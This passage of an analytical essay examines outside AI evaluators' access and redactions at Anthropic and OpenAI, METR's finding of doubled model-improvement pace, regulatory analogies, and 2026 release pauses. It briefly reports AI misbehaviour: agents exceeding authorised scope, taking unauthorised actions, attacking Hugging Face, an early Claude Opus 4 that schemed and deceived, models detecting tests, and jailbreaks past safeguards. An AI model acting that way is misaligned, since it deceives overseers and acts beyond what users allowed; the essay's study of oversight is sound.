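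| OpenAI's stated practice, October 2026 | OpenAI says it does not seek approval of the full text | Confidential information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a developer can avoid redactions altogether by showing evaluators nothing sensitive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under some of the strictest terms in the table, since Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology. But the reviewers had worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had few other secrets to reveal.

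### The control that companies asked for

Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By October 8, according to one of these people, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand.

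Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to returning evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. This matches the approval rule in its lowest tier, so the reply partly confirms the complaint. If new evaluators make more mistakes, as they may well do, the company could correct them in a published response instead of holding a veto.

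OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. An evaluator's freedom under this practice depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If everything an evaluator learns inside the company is confidential, the right to redact could amount to almost the same thing as a right to approve the report.

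The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. One proposal was to have employees observe embedded teams at work. This would make private interviews nearly impossible, since an employee with doubts about a safety test is unlikely to raise them in front of a colleague who is watching for leaks. Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Separate teams with a strict barrier between them would protect secrets with fewer drawbacks.

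OpenAI has a procedure for getting a company statement about something an assessor has learned informally, which can keep an honest misunderstanding out of a report. But suppose an engineer says her team dropped a test because the model kept failing it, and the company says the team only postponed it. The assessor should be able to publish both accounts without identifying the engineer. If the company won't give a statement, the assessor should report that too.

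A developer can also influence a report without removing any facts. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood redacted parts of their report and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they admitted that, in drafting, editing and redacting the report, they were influenced by the worry that a harsh one might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

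It is reasonable for evaluators to worry about losing access, and for readers to suspect that this worry affects what they publish. An evaluator who softens a report may keep the access she needs to write more, but readers can't tell how much she softened it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. METR and Redwood deserve credit for admitting the pressure. Evaluators could also give the public authority the draft they wrote before the developer commented, and publish a short list of the changes.

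### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows that an evaluator can learn a great deal under these terms, though little of it may reach the public. The pace matters because AI systems that greatly speed up AI research could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026, so the total was roughly half a year of one person's work.

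thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of what it saw. The records covered unreleased models' benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR were, it believed, the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases because it considered it too sensitive.

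For its main measurement, METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Their scores rose about 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices of analysis, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

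METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

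METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions also covered the detailed list of what METR had seen, which METR replaced with a summary. METR explained that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

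In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's text, METR concedes that the report falls short of evidence transparency and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. It also discloses that the team disagreed about the headline figure. Most of the METR staff on the project, but not all, thought that progress had roughly doubled.

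### What the public risk report left out

METR's companion review compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in private. The private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

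METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5% below two, a very small gap for something this hard to measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which turned an estimate close to an important threshold into a statement that the company was on the safe side of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". An outsider with only the public version could not have discovered this. This finding is the clearest benefit of METR's access, and METR could share it without publishing any research secrets.

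METR still considered the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but Cotra's own reading of the acceleration report was more alarming. In a post that thezvi quotes, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said the information was commercially sensitive and that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. He called the redactions a trade-off and thought the company had made the right call, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

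His second reason is serious. If a rival could copy whatever had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it might bring dangerous systems months closer. Readers who fear rapid progress have more reason to accept this argument. thezvi, who is very worried about rapid progress, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report.

But Anthropic's two reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. A company that wanted only to protect its profits could give the same safety argument. Some of the missing evidence might also be harmless to publish. For example, the public would learn a lot about the risk from a statement that a shortage of computing power would slow progress within a year, and rivals would get no method to copy. METR can judge better than the public which redactions were necessary, but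 the two rights it described for this assessment did not include saying whether the redactions were justified.

METR would have that right under the terms of the embedded programme. The assessment used older terms because it began before the programme did, but Anthropic could have applied the new terms, which it announced three weeks before METR published the assessment.

The new terms might not have allowed METR to publish much of the missing evidence. Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and if the predefined categories are broad enough to include it, METR could again be unable to publish the same material. The public would at least learn whether METR objected. Readers can't tell how narrow the categories are without seeing the list, which Anthropic could publish without revealing any secret it covers.

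### Checking a conclusion without its evidence

Readers can check parts of METR's assessment. METR and Anthropic give matching accounts of the access and the redactions, and Anthropic would have had good reason to object to an invented finding. Outsiders can also track released models on public benchmarks, but according to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The results that count against this reading come from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

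Readers can also check whether the published numbers are consistent. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, a figure METR based partly on informal polls. This could be consistent with only a doubling of progress. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes about 54% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. This example doesn't show that both figures are right.

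The finding about bottlenecks is much harder to check because outside experts can't see the evidence for it. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed as it saw more, so another expert with the same evidence might disagree. The guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is hard to check for the same reason. Later events will test some of these claims, but a regulator who has to decide this month can't wait for them.

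When the evidence for a finding isn't published, a reader has to judge the finding by how reliable the evaluator is. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and an evaluator then reports that it has. If the evaluator reports a doubling 90% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises to about 82%. If the false-positive rate is 20% instead of 5%, the chance rises to only about 53%. Published evidence is one of the main ways to find out how often an evaluator makes such errors.

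METR has published unfavourable conclusions about Anthropic more than once, which gives readers some reason to trust it. But a worrying finding may also suit the company, so it doesn't by itself prove the evaluator's honesty. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

A second evaluator could read the full report in confidence and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the redactions were necessary. This evaluator would need to be independent of both METR and Anthropic. The public still couldn't check the evidence itself, but it would be misled only if both evaluators made the same mistake.

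METR could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the unredacted report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If Anthropic released the full version in two years, when its research methods might be out of date, anyone could confirm that it matched the one METR wrote in 2026. The fingerprint would reveal nothing in the meantime, but METR and Anthropic would know that readers might eventually check their statements against the evidence.

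thezvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members to read METR's full report. A committee could read it now in a closed session and question METR's staff about the evidence they couldn't publish. Its members would still need advisers who could understand the answers, and they would have to keep Anthropic's methods from its competitors.

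## What vetoes and published warnings have achieved

A congressional committee that read METR's full report could embarrass Anthropic, but reading it would not give the committee the power to stop a release. Governments have used both vetoes and publicity in older fields, forbidding some products until an agency approves them and publishing inspectors' findings about others. Researchers have studied the results in drug approval and restaurant hygiene for much longer than in AI.

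### Drug approval

The FDA's best-known success came before the agency had its present powers. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly objected that the evidence of safety was too thin. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but few were American, because the company had only handed out samples in the United States. Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first objected. Her veto worked because the company had to supply evidence of safety and she could delay sales while she waited for it.

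The FDA now often consults committees of outside experts, who vote in public but can't bind the agency. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the committees' advice from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency did. The FDA departed from the advice about 22% of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest.

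This fits the suspicion that an agency with a veto fears approving a bad product more than refusing a good one. But FDA staff study the data in more detail than a committee can in a day or two, and the figures don't show who was right.

Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is the most famous case of the FDA being more lenient than its advisory committee. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other found no benefit. In November 2020, the committee voted on whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

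The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It judged that the drug was reasonably likely to help patients because evidence showed that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in their brains. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three of the committee's members resigned after the approval.

The committee's view may still have had some effect, since hospitals and insurers could read its reasons. Several large hospitals declined to give patients the drug, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Nobody can say how much the vote contributed, because Medicare carried out its own review, and the high price and the risk of brain swelling also discouraged people from using the drug.

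### Is the FDA too strict?

A conventional trial gives a drug that doesn't work a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to work out what percentage would do patients the least harm overall, counting the harm from useless drugs that pass and from good drugs that fail. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

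The best figure was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this reckoning, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The FDA is more flexible in practice than a single percentage implies, particularly with cancer drugs, so the real gap is probably smaller. But the result is a good reason to doubt any general claim that regulators with a veto are too cautious or not cautious enough.

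The calculation follows the same logic as the blocking rule for AI models, but it needs inputs that AI evaluators don't have. Drug trials measure outcomes such as deaths, and they assign patients to groups at random. If 150 of 1,000 patients die on a drug and 200 of 1,000 die on a placebo, the difference is an estimate of the drug's effect. No one can run such a trial on catastrophes. If twenty models were used for a year and none caused a disaster, a statistician still couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that each had a 14% chance of causing one that year.

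Unlike a drug, some models can also detect when they are being tested. A drug's risks fall mostly on patients who agreed to take it, while a model's can fall on people who never agreed to use it.

Aducanumab also shows the danger of settling for something easier to measure. The drug cleared the amyloid, which was what the FDA measured, but the agency still couldn't be sure that patients would benefit. An AI regulator would face the same danger if it relied on how long a model's safeguards withstand attack. The FDA's record supports the idea that a veto can prevent great harm, but it can't be used to estimate how often an AI regulator would be right.

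### Restaurant grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. An A meant a score of at least 90 out of 100. Inspectors had checked much the same things before, but few diners had seen the results.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after the change, inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, supporters of disclosure cited this as evidence that publishing a finding can protect people without banning anything.

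Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They did not confirm that grades had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. When they applied the same analysis to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found a similar apparent effect.

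This removes the best evidence in the earlier study, because the hospital figures were the only outcome that restaurants and inspectors couldn't influence directly. Higher scores are less convincing because inspectors award them, and an inspector who has found 11 points' worth of faults may be tempted to overlook two of those points and give the restaurant an A. The reanalysis leaves the claim that grades prevented illness without good support, though it doesn't prove that grades are useless.

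Published warnings are less likely to influence customers in AI than in restaurants. A diner can understand the hygiene grade at the door immediately and avoid food poisoning by walking away. A company choosing a coding assistant would have to read a long, partly redacted report, and the people at risk from the model might be someone else's customers.

### The June 2026 halt

The US government has taken a frontier model out of use at least once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, covering two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the order required any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, to have an approved export licence to use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying,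 Anthropic cut off access for all users.

The evidence seems to have come from other companies. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and others had warned the department that jailbreaks could get past the models' safeguards. Amazon invests heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Anthropic said the order rested on a misunderstanding of a possible Fable jailbreak. The public accounts don't establish how serious the weakness was or whether anyone had exploited it.

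The halt ended in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 "trusted" American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on June 30. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable returned to general use from July 1, while Mythos stayed limited to vetted organisations.

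This was effectively a veto. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The restriction took effect within hours and secured a promise from Anthropic. It also cut off Mythos for two weeks to organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own systems, the kind of harm from delay that opponents of a veto warn about.

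Whether the order made anyone safer depends on what the jailbreak could do. The officials' motive is also uncertain, because the Defense Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March and the company was fighting the label in court. Officials may have acted purely on the warning, but the dispute makes that hard for them to prove.

The government got a similar result from OpenAI without issuing an order. CNA reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

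### What developers stopped on their own

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent with this fault might, for example, finish its task and then change files nobody had asked it to touch.

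OpenAI's reported reason for holding back the model was its own testing, and no outside evaluator is credited in the account. Those who want developers to decide think the system should work this way. But OpenAI was under scrutiny because its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and Altman had just promised to admit evaluators. The company therefore had more reason than usual to hold back a doubtful model. It can also reverse the decision at any time.

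Anthropic has held models back as well. In April, it gave an early version of Mythos only to selected companies, so they could strengthen their defences against its hacking abilities. In August, it paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions in tests for which it had switched off their usual cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work.

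That pause has a clearer cause than most of the decisions in this record, because Anthropic itself tied it to the incidents.

### Anthropic after METR's November reports

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* lists further steps:

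- Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones.
- It has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models.
- It has moved staff to security and monitoring, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

METR had reported 25 days earlier that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The dates leave considerable doubt about whether publication worked.

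| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 to October 29 | METR examines Anthropic's internal data |
| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares mentions a pretraining delay of "more than a month" |
| November 2 | An amended prospectus says Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration |
| November 5 | METR publishes its two reports |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
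| November 10 | A second amendment says Anthropic has met the threshold |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| November 30 | Amodei announces the delay and the other steps |

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, points out the line in the October prospectus. Anthropic had already decided by October 26 to delay pretraining, so METR's publication on November 5 can't have caused that decision. METR's work inside the company might have, because its staff had been interviewing Anthropic's researchers since August. But the reason given in the prospectus was better protection against theft of the model's weights, which METR was not studying. Amodei later gave alignment as an additional reason. He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,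 2026).

The pause in general releases doesn't fit METR's findings well either. Tech Trenches says the pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, but METR's reports were about the speed of research. Anthropic also released two new models four days after METR published.

The 14-day wait is the most likely effect of METR's work, because it deals directly with AI speeding up the development of better AI. But Amodei had described that process in his September essay, before METR finished. ETV Bharat reported that when Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied to METR on November 5, he already promised "new steps" on safety and security. Anthropic had probably been preparing some of them for a while.

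The wait is also short. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety from the wait, and decides for itself which work qualifies.

### The threshold

The other possible example of METR's influence is Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of a bot, describes the threshold. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects a doubling of its pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

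METR called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the statement to investors rests on a forecast.

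Anthropic's duty to investors may have done more than METR's review to get this fact published, though the review may have brought the announcement forward. The prospectus had warned three days before METR published that the threshold might be imminent, and securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to correct its filings before it sold shares. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only Anthropic's safety pages would have missed what an investor reading the filing on November 10 would have learned.

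Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy calls for records of critical development work, more ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic's announcement of the delay on November 30 also did it little harm with investors. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the stock at the close, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But the rise does make it harder to argue that the delay was a painful concession.

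Publicity may have more effect through politics. In his essay, Amodei asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a way to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That goes further than his September request for embedded evaluators. If Congress passes such a law, METR's figures will probably have helped its supporters, along with the summer's incidents and Anthropic's own warnings.

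### Has an outside evaluator ever delayed a release?

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a frontier model's release because of an outside evaluator's finding. The June halt comes closest, but the warning came from companies such as Amazon, and an official with legal power acted on it. The American government's testing centre had also examined the model, but apparently had little influence on the result.

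Findings by outside evaluators have changed models and their safeguards. In 2025, Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), and released a later version in which it said the problem was largely fixed. Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour in early versions, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

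The effect is clearer where an evaluator finds a specific flaw. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. The company had no reason to argue, since the fix took little work and the product could stay on sale.

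A developer has to do much more to act on a finding that a model is too dangerous to release. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that the major companies already have outsiders test their models before release, but that this doesn't give the tests any "teeth".

There may be no known case because embedded evaluation is so new. Evaluators may also not have found anything bad enough, developers may have ignored what they found, or a confidentiality agreement may have hidden a delay. A developer may also fix a model early because it knows that METR will examine it, just as drug companies abandon weak drugs before applying to the FDA. That would be a success for evaluators, but outsiders would not see it.

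In the cases of 2026, as in the study of restaurant grades, it is also hard to separate the effect of publication from the effect of other events. Los Angeles introduced grades just after a salmonella outbreak. METR published just after a summer of incidents, during a campaign for new laws and two weeks before Anthropic sold its shares, and any of these could have made Anthropic more careful. There are only a few developers, and OpenAI and Google faced much of the same pressure, so there is no good comparison group.

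On a more practical level, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for pretraining. Outsiders can't measure a delay if they first learn of the schedule when the company changes it. A developer could address this by giving a public authority its planned dates for training, internal use and release before an evaluation begins, and recording each later change and the reason. The authority could keep the dates secret until release. If a developer then moved a launch from March to May a week after receiving a critical report, and recorded why, that would be the first case that could show an evaluator's influence.
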